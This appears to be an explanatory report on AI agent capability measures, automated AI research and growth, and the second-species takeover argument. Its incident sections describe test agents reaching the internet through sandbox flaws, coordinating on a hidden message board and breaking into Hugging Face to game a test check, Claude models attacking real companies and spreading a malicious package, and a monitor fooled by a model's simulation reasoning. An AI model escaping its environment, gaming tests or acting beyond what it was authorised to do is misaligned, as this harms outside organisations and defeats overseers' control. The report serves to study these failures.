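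The tasks are also unlike most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and argues that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when it was scored automatically. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's records of its own staff's work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of rapid improvement on tasks a computer can check than of how much of a job an agent can take over.

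The time horizon also does not measure what an agent does when it cannot complete a task. People can leave an agent running on an impossible task for as long as they are willing to pay for it, and several of the 2026 incidents started with a task the agent could not complete in the intended way.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent had to find a weakness in a program and use it to obtain a secret answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, and that OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. OpenAI had also reduced the models' usual safeguards to find out what they could do.

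The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, investigated the incident for OpenAI, which did not pay METR. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) reports that they found about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 worked together on the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

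The agents were trying to pass the test. Most already had the correct answer through a shortcut, but some had read in a published description of the test that it also checked how an agent got its answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. Such models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of that reasoning shows they noticed the problem. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it still needed a solution. Another hesitated over harming real systems, and a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

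Staff at Hugging Face and OpenAI ended the activity. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion and stopped it on their own systems, and the company reported it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own test (OpenAI, 2026). On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate and begin stopping the runs, and they made the connection the next day. By then the agents had taken control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, a group of linked computers.

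OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who handled an outage in early July did not realise how much this mattered. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages, but by the time the rebuild was complete on 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

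The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and in September the company disclosed a fourth. In every case, people had given a Claude model a fictional scenario, told it that it had no internet access, and asked it to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. A misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests had left the internet connection open, and the instructions did not limit where the model could search.

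| Model | What it did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | No person intervened, and the model continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | The public library that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour |
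| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organizations' systems and read a user's personal information | No person intervened, and the model's earlier attempts to abandon the task had failed |

In each run, a single model worked alone for about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open until the July review, and the first two affected organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

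Anthropic first said that the break-ins were mostly operational failures, because the models had reasonably believed what people told them. After closer study, it revised this explanation in September and now attributes the break-ins partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

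Anthropic tested that conclusion by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer instruction might have prevented that incident. The internal research model seems to have stopped by luck, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

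Newer models behave somewhat better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Those models always stated first, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

At a conference in November, Russell said, "We are already seeing significant loss of control events happening." Hindustan Times reports that his main example was OpenAI losing its own computers to the agents it was testing, and that he thought something similar could easily happen in financial markets. In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours argues that people are losing control of AI agents generally.

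Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human character to software and hides more important issues. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the incidents are far from the science-fiction scenario of AI rapidly becoming too capable to control. He also suspects AI companies of exaggerating their systems' abilities because publicity attracts investment. Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight.

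These positions conflict less than they seem to, because whether an agent is rogue depends largely on whose goal it pursues, while Russell is talking about whether people could limit what it did. An agent can pursue an assigned goal so recklessly that nobody can limit it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* explains that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the Hugging Face agents were misbehaving but not rogue, since they got out of their test environment but then tried to pass a test.

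It is harder to say whether the agents at OpenAI were still pursuing an assigned goal. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, says they were not. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's view that the agents had adopted a goal of "cheating" and went to great lengths to conceal the evidence. OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could break into particular programs, so an agent that got the answer elsewhere defeated the purpose of the test, even if cheating could be described as a means to the assigned goal of passing it.

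A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge should improve as it learns more, but the panel argues that greater ability can make a system pursuing the wrong goal more dangerous. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, while Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally become less common in its released models over time.

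Many security specialists blame the companies instead. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it adds that controlling agents is still an unsolved problem, and that these methods will not be enough as agents improve. Anthropic likewise says that closing the internet connection would have prevented its own incidents, but that a model should behave properly even when other safeguards fail. Bad security explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked real companies.

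### What counts as losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's incident fit this definition while it lasted. The company had tried and failed to constrain its agents, and when it accidentally cleared their message board, they built another. People eventually stopped them, but through luck and vigilance at two companies, which is hard to call reliable. The panel does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and says on its page about the brief that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

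The Anthropic incidents fit this definition less well. Anthropic could have ended any of the runs at any time, but it did not know that it needed to. Whether it had lost the ability to stop them or merely failed to use it is partly a matter of wording, as it is for a driver who falls asleep in a car with working brakes. Watching might not have been enough in the worst case. When Anthropic later tested its new monitoring systems on the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed Mythos 5's because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

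The broader definition from Chin and colleagues, which treats control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, separates the cases better. It requires that people can set and change goals, have a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening, and have enough capacity to deal with obstacles. It also requires that the parts of their system have goals that fit the overall one.

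OpenAI could set goals, but it failed the other three requirements. Some of its staff noticed the agents' messages in May, but the right people did not learn enough to act. Its defences could not keep up with hundreds of agents looking for a way round them, and the agents pursued a pass mark, which did not fit the purpose of the test. Anthropic's main failure was that for up to seven months nobody there noticed that its models had entered real systems.

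Chin and colleagues also hold that control depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. OpenAI lost control of a test and part of its research computers, but not of its products or customer data. Hugging Face temporarily lost control of some private data. It had never run the agents, so it had no control over them to lose, and the UN panel's definition describes its case poorly. People may also lose control at one level while keeping it at a higher one. None of the incidents threatened humanity's ability to feed or govern itself.

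An agreed term for smaller failures would help. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that three US government agencies adopted the term "control incident" in October. It means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fit this definition well, although Anthropic's instructions were loose enough that people could disagree about what the limits were.

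Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes another test, that control has failed when the responsible people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain an unauthorised action in the time available. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in 10 of its 122 test runs had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, and it shut the runs down and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers. OpenAI also began stopping its agents on the day of its alert, but by then they had been back on the internet for 11 days. Both organisations could still switch their agents off, but how much harm an agent could do first depended mostly on how soon somebody noticed.

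## What happens to growth when machines do the research

New ideas come from human researchers, whose numbers no longer rise automatically with income. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) uses this change to explain why growth accelerated over 10,000 years but has held steady in the leading economies for the last 150. Machines that did research could restore the feedback between income and ideas, since a richer economy can build more machines.

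### Why ideas get harder to find

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity has fallen in farming and medicine. One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. Another, called the burden of knowledge, is that each generation has to learn more before it reaches an unanswered question.

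A fall in researchers' average ability may explain roughly half of the measured decline. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a RAND report, cites an estimate that it has fallen by about 48 per cent as the profession has expanded.

Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation like the one in Jones's simulation of the Industrial Revolution:

dA/dt = d × R^m × A^f

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort, d is a constant and the exponent m is usually below 1, as in that simulation. The exponent f is positive if existing knowledge helps people find new ideas, and negative if the easy ideas have already been found. Because ideas are nonrival, R is the total effort of everyone doing research, regardless of how many people use the results.

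Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, d × R^m × A^(f−1). If f is below 1, this rate falls as technology improves unless research effort keeps rising. Steady growth then requires:

growth rate of A = m/(1 − f) × growth rate of R

If m is 0.75 and f is −0.25, the fraction is 0.6, so technology improves by 1.2 per cent a year when the number of researchers rises by 2 per cent a year.

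### Growth with a shrinking population

Jones argued in 2022 that a shrinking population would eventually end growth. With the same m and f, if technology is improving by 1 per cent a year when the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 per cent a year, technology levels off at about 2.2 times its starting level. Each generation of researchers adds less than the one before, and the total they add is finite, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one.

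The number of researchers could keep growing for a long time. By Sytsma's figures, about 0.5 per cent of workers do research, and that share doubles roughly every 40 years. At that pace it would take about 130 years to reach 5 per cent, and the number of researchers would keep rising even if the population fell by 1 per cent a year. But the share cannot rise forever, and a society that moves most of its able people into research has fewer left for other work.

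### The feedback when machines do research

Now let A stand for the quality of AI software, and let AI systems do all the research on it. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers. R therefore rises in step with A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = constant × A^(m+f)

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(m+f−1). This is the equation behind hyperbolic growth, with m + f − 1 in place of B, so growth accelerates if m + f is above 1. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

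| m + f | Length of successive doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years | Never |

At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years. At 0.5, each takes 1.41 times as long as the last. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better in every case, but they take a working lifetime longer in the slowest case than in the fastest. As in Roodman's projection, the infinity in the first case is not literal, and growth would speed up only until something outside the equation stopped it.

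Writers call such an acceleration an intelligence explosion. The fullest recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) by Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use r for the returns to research effort, which is m/(1 − f) in the notation above. If f is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when m + f is above 1. They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about 18 months.

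These estimates come from limited historical data on human researchers, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. Even below the threshold for an explosion, a burst of rapid progress is possible, though other limits would reduce its size. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. With m at 0.75, a thousandfold increase in R would make progress about 180 times faster at first, even if m + f were only 0.5 and progress then slowed.

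The feedback could also spread beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of other research led to infinite growth within six years.

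### What could slow the feedback

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models. A thousand times more artificial researchers would then spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from much smaller tests, and better predictions would shorten the wait. Nobody outside the AI companies has the data to settle whether experiments must grow with the models.

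Some steps take time however many researchers work on them. A training run can last three months or more. Data could also run short, since after 2028 the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress. In coding and mathematics, AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from which ones work, but experiments in biology take longer because cells need time to grow.

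Tasks that machines cannot do would limit the gain too. Suppose people must still do 10 per cent of a research project's work. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/100 of its old time, so it goes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than ten times faster. Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the Jones of the population argument, similarly treats AI's effect on research as depending on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong such bottlenecks are. Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough, because the share of work left to people keeps shrinking.

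The basic equation measures research effort as a single quantity, which obscures this problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the number of tasks an AI system can do from how efficiently it does them, and uses METR's time horizons to estimate the number of tasks. Doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies of the same AI researcher to run, but it doesn't give them the ability to design a good experiment if they lacked it before.

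Energy and chips set a physical limit on growth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list power supplies, electricity grids, cooling and the difficulty of shrinking chips further as possible constraints, although their calculations assume that enough investment would overcome them. Sytsma cites a projection that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly four times their 2022 level. Expanding quickly also costs more than expanding slowly, so Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and growth, includes the cost of adjusting investment.

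### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compared two extreme futures for an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and companies can add agents by buying more computing. Output in the two worlds is:

Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

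K is physical capital, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of agents and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. Nobody knows ω, so Sytsma let it vary from 1 to 10. In the simulations, investment in computing varied from 0.3 to 10 per cent of output, and the price of computing fell by 15 per cent a year until it reached a floor. AI tools made each human researcher between 10 and 90 per cent more productive. The table shows average results from 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

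| | Average growth per year | Output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 per cent | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 per cent | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8 per cent | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's. A few simulations with extremely fast growth account for much of that difference. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 per cent, and after 20 years at that rate its economy would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of simulations, where computing was scarce and the agents were little better than people. The number of agents that a given amount of computing could run affected the results most. Growth took off only when agents made up nearly the whole research workforce.

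Agent World has a built-in advantage because Sytsma assumes away the limit that the number of humans places on growth in Tool World. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, that displaced workers cause no upheaval, and that human and artificial workers are perfect substitutes. The results are therefore closer to an upper bound on the economic gain from agents than to a forecast, although agents better than any Sytsma considered could produce larger gains.

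Even with these assumptions, the case for agents depends on how much risk a society will accept. Sytsma calculated how large Tool World's unmodeled benefits, such as safety, would have to be to offset its lower output until 2045. A planner who strongly dislikes risk would need benefits worth about 1.2 years of present output, and one who hardly minds it would need about 2.8 years. The cautious planner needs less because most of Agent World's advantage comes from a few lucky simulations. Sytsma considers this a low bar if Tool World prevents a catastrophe. Extending the calculation beyond 2045 raises the range to 2.4–7.7 years.

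### Hardware and software

Economists usually divide production into capital and labour, which works less well when a machine can do mental work. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and software*, divide it into physical action and instructions instead. Their "hardware" includes human muscles as well as machines, and their "software" includes human thought as well as computer programs. Baking bread, for example, takes an oven and somebody to load it, as well as a recipe and somebody or something to follow it.

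Under this division, the Industrial Revolution mostly replaced people within hardware, as engines took over from muscles. Demand for human thought rose because every new machine needed instructions. Computers replace people within software, so the earlier shift of workers from physical to mental jobs is weak evidence that people will find new work if machines take over the mental jobs too.

Growiec and colleagues estimated that human mental work accounted for about 42 per cent of growth in the United States between 1968 and 2019, software for 28 per cent, physical capital for 24 per cent and physical labour for 6 per cent. These figures depend on a rough method for splitting equipment between hardware and software. When the team allowed for changes in what each job involves, software's share rose to 47 per cent.

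Their predictions depend mainly on whether machines will be able to do every essential mental task.

| Scenario | Can machines do every essential mental task? | Other condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | No | Past discoveries make new ones harder | Slows but never quite stops |
| Balanced growth | No | Past discoveries do not make new ones harder | About 2 to 3 per cent a year, or slightly more |
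| Accelerated growth | Yes | None | 20 to 30 per cent a year |
| Singularity | Yes | A new kind of hardware replaces today's chips | Perhaps ten times faster again |

Growiec and colleagues mainly forecast that growth will accelerate. An economy growing at 25 per cent a year doubles in about three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 per cent. But this growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic, because better instructions cannot fully replace physical action. A bakery with one oven can keep improving its recipes, but the oven still limits how many loaves it can bake. Once AI software becomes abundant, output can grow only as fast as people or machines build more hardware, so Growiec and colleagues tie growth to the historical growth of general computing power. AI software could improve explosively in a laboratory while the wider economy grew much more slowly.

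The forecast fails if even one essential mental task needs a person. Human thought would then remain the bottleneck, as it is now, and growth would stay close to its present rate.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most direct measure of automated AI research. It rates its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. None of the measured work had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

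The increase is large, but the measurement is weak. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI and the lack of a standard method. Staff surveys are not clearly better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at judging how much AI helps them.

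A share of tasks also does not show how much faster research is going. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a boost to its staff's productivity about ten times larger than the one it had observed, which implies making staff something like 40 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making them about five times faster would be enough.

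The disagreement changes the value of m in the feedback equation. If making staff five times faster doubles progress, m is about 0.43, and f must be above 0.57 for growth to accelerate. If doubling progress requires making staff 40 times faster, m is about 0.19, and f must be above 0.81. Both values of m are probably too low for software alone, because overall progress also depends on new chips, which faster software staff do not produce.

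Tests of research skill have given mixed results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, when the organisation gave six models some of its staff's tasks in November, none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models on Epoch AI's own index. Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably getting close.

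Computing capacity is growing fast without any explosion. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. This 2.5-fold annual growth is down from about sixfold in 2023, but still many times faster than the 20 to 30 per cent that Growiec and colleagues assume. However, it covers specialized chips that remain a small part of the economy, and Growiec and Prettner expect output to follow general-purpose computing and robots.

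### Wages and the human share of income

Automating production could speed up growth even if people kept doing the research, because machines could then build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find the effect dramatic. The effect on wages is a separate question that can be worked through with Sytsma's equation for Agent World.

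Suppose the agents do nine times as much work as the human workforce, so that total labour is ten times larger. With the same capital and technology, output rises about 4.5-fold, but the wage falls by about 55 per cent because each worker has a tenth as much capital. Extra people lowered incomes in a Malthusian economy for a similar reason, but there the scarce input was land. Companies can build more capital, and if they also increase it tenfold, output reaches ten times its old level and the wage returns to where it started.

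Human workers' share of output falls from 65 per cent to 6.5 per cent when the agents arrive, whether or not companies build the extra capital. Better technology also makes human workers more productive in this model, so their wages could still rise while their share of income shrinks. Sytsma does not analyse the distribution of income.

Growiec and colleagues are more pessimistic about wages. They argue that once AI can do every mental task, people will have jobs only while they cost less than the machines. If people and machines are perfect substitutes and markets are competitive, wages stay constant while output soars. If people still have an advantage in some work, wages can rise, but more slowly than output. Labour's share of American income averaged about 61 per cent between 1968 and 2019. With constant wages and output growing at 20 per cent a year, that share would drop below 10 per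 cent within ten years.

The evidence on AI so far fits Tool World better. Sytsma cites studies in which current systems complement human workers instead of replacing them, which raises the value of human work. That could continue as long as most jobs still need people for some part. But these studies are a poor guide to wages after that, because the last tasks that need people can pay very well until machines learn to do them.

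A falling labour share need not make people poor, since somebody receives the rest of the income. Growiec and colleagues suggest that governments could redistribute the returns from computing, or that many people could own the chips. Neither would happen automatically, and people whose work nobody needs may have less political power to demand either. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own roughly nine-tenths of the stock held by households. Growiec (2025), in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, expects that future growth will most likely no longer benefit humanity.

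## Whether machines could dominate humans as humans dominate other animals

Humans gained power over other animals by continually improving their technology. Machines that did most of the world's research would also be able to do this, and the second-species argument holds that they could use that ability to gain similar power over people.

The worry that machines could dominate humans is older than computers. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) quotes an 1847 article by Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, as perhaps the first speculation that computing devices could threaten humanity's existence. Samuel Butler developed the theme much further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country bans machines after a civil war over them. The mathematician Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture. He thought that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people's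 "feeble powers", and that we should expect them to take control.

### Gorillas, sparrows and the premises

Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the lineage that became human. Gorillas now survive only where people leave them room, although few people wish them harm. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are.

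Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl chick to help them build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. The others answer that finding an owl egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. Bostrom does not tell the ending. Unlike the ancestors of gorillas, who had no say in whether humans evolved, the sparrows choose to bring the owl home and have time to study owls first.

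Ngo named the second-species argument in *AGI safety from first principles*, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with broad abilities like a person's. The table lists the historical claim behind Ngo's version, then its four claims about AI.

| Claim | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|
| Humans dominate other species because of their superior mental abilities | Human history |
| People will build machines much more intelligent than themselves | Progress in AI |
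| Those machines will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals | How companies train AI and what customers pay for |
| Their goals will conflict with what people want | The behaviour of AI systems |
| The machines will gain control of humanity's future | Human history, and how quickly and openly AI develops |

The conclusion follows only if all four claims about AI are true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41 per cent. Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six claims and in 2021 put the chance of all six coming true by 2070 at about 5 per cent. A year later he raised the figure to more than 10 per cent.

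Ngo is most confident that people will build such machines and least confident that the machines will pursue large-scale goals. He worries that his reasoning about goals treats machines too much like people. Humans succeeded partly because of a relentless drive to survive, which a machine may lack. The incidents of 2026 only partly support the claim that machines will pursue large-scale goals. Agents worked for hours without direction and persisted when a task seemed impossible, but Anthropic found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the exercise.

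### One clever machine and a population of them

Accumulated technology and cooperation explain the growth of human dominance over other animals better than individual intelligence does. A machine more intelligent than people would therefore not necessarily gain the same power over them directly. Much would depend on what it could draw on besides its own intelligence.

Ngo imagines dropping one modern person into the Stone Age. That person would know far more science than anyone else, but Ngo very much doubts that they could take over the world. They could be in only one place at a time, could not send messages quickly, and might die in an accident. They would also have almost no infrastructure. Somebody who knew how to make steel would still have to find ore, build a furnace and persuade people who had never seen metal to help.

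Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, similarly compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or permanent ruin.) Grace also notes that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. So a machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann should not be expected to invent better weapons by itself. A machine twice as clever as anyone alive could buy a larger share of existing technology, but its technology would not be twice as good.

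Machines would therefore have to outdo human societies, not just individual people. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), humans have gone further than any other species in achieving together what an individual could not. Machines have some advantages here, most clearly that a computer can copy a trained model exactly, whereas people make mistakes when they learn a long procedure from one another. Training a model also takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has trained one capable system can probably run many copies of it. Ngo thinks the phrase "second species" fits better once there are thousands of copies.

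Machines can also read far more than any person. But Grace notes that people learn from habits and from working beside others, and that a factory contains knowledge its owner may never have seen written down. The lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank was partly of this kind. Machines have also begun to add to shared knowledge by doing part of the AI companies' research under human supervision.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face cooperated on a larger scale than any chimpanzee community has, and their messages let them use one another's discoveries. This gave them a small, short-lived body of shared knowledge, though their similar tasks made cooperation easier. Their readiness to accept goals from one another helps a group work together, but it would also let an outsider mislead the whole group.

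If culture explains human dominance, there is less reason to fear a single brilliant machine and more reason to fear a large population of machines that share what they learn. Grace, who doubts much of the case for AI risk, guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using humanity's knowledge and at coordinating.

Machines would not need to beat people at everything to dominate them. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, yet humans still have power over them. He is answering Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, who argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. But one superhuman ability is not enough. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that calculators are better than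 anyone at arithmetic but have no power over people. Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring power includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

### Whether people with tools could keep up

People will also become more capable as their tools improve, so Grace compares an AI agent with a person who has the best available tools. An agent that made pictures would have worked much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If every advance in agents also produced an equally powerful tool for people, agents might never get far ahead of them.

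Grace accepts that agents would keep some advantages. It may be impossible to build a tool equivalent to a given agent. An agent can also choose each step with the final goal in view, while a tool that does one part of a job has no information about the rest. An ability inside the mind is also easier to use than a separate device. People who can multiply quickly in their heads will do it while buying groceries, when most others would not bother to take out a calculator. But anyone can take out a calculator before buying a house. Grace concludes that agents may do much better than people with tools at quick, small tasks and only slightly better at large, important ones.

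As of 2026, AI agents have weakened this objection, at least for software. They finish many tasks that take an expert several hours, and checking each of their steps can cancel most of the gain in speed. Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat a program alone. Programs are now so strong that a person can add almost nothing.

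People still contribute more to work that requires judgement, and even the strongest models fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Grace also argues that employers will prefer people for some work because nobody can be sure what an AI system's values are. The break-ins of 2026 strengthened that argument, because the agents did things that neither their makers nor their testers had asked for.

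### Mice, elephants and clever people

Some nonhuman animals are much cleverer than the animals around them but do not dominate them. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Grace similarly observes that elephants do not rule gnats.

Intelligence is not decisive among people either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but would hardly make them powerful. Grace doubts that people are too alike for differences in intelligence to matter much, because the range of human ability can be wide. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while estimates of the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points.

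The best answer to the examples from animals is that intelligence may bring dominance only above a threshold, where a species can keep building on its own knowledge. Chimpanzees are below that threshold, so their relationship with mice is a poor guide to what happens above it. Machines don't have to cross it by themselves, because people train them on much of what humanity has written. Progress in 2026 has strengthened this answer by showing that AI agents can use that knowledge in long tasks.

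Neanderthals are perhaps the closest biological case of a second species with accumulated technology. They made complex stone tools, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and the Neanderthals' small numbers contributed. The two groups also interbred, which is why most people outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestry. This case supports the second-species argument better than the example of the mice, but it is not a clear conquest of one species by another.

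### Machines that people design

Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution. People, however, can try to steer the development of machines. Companies choose what data to train a model on and which behaviour to reward, and they can test the model before they sell it or decide not to build it.

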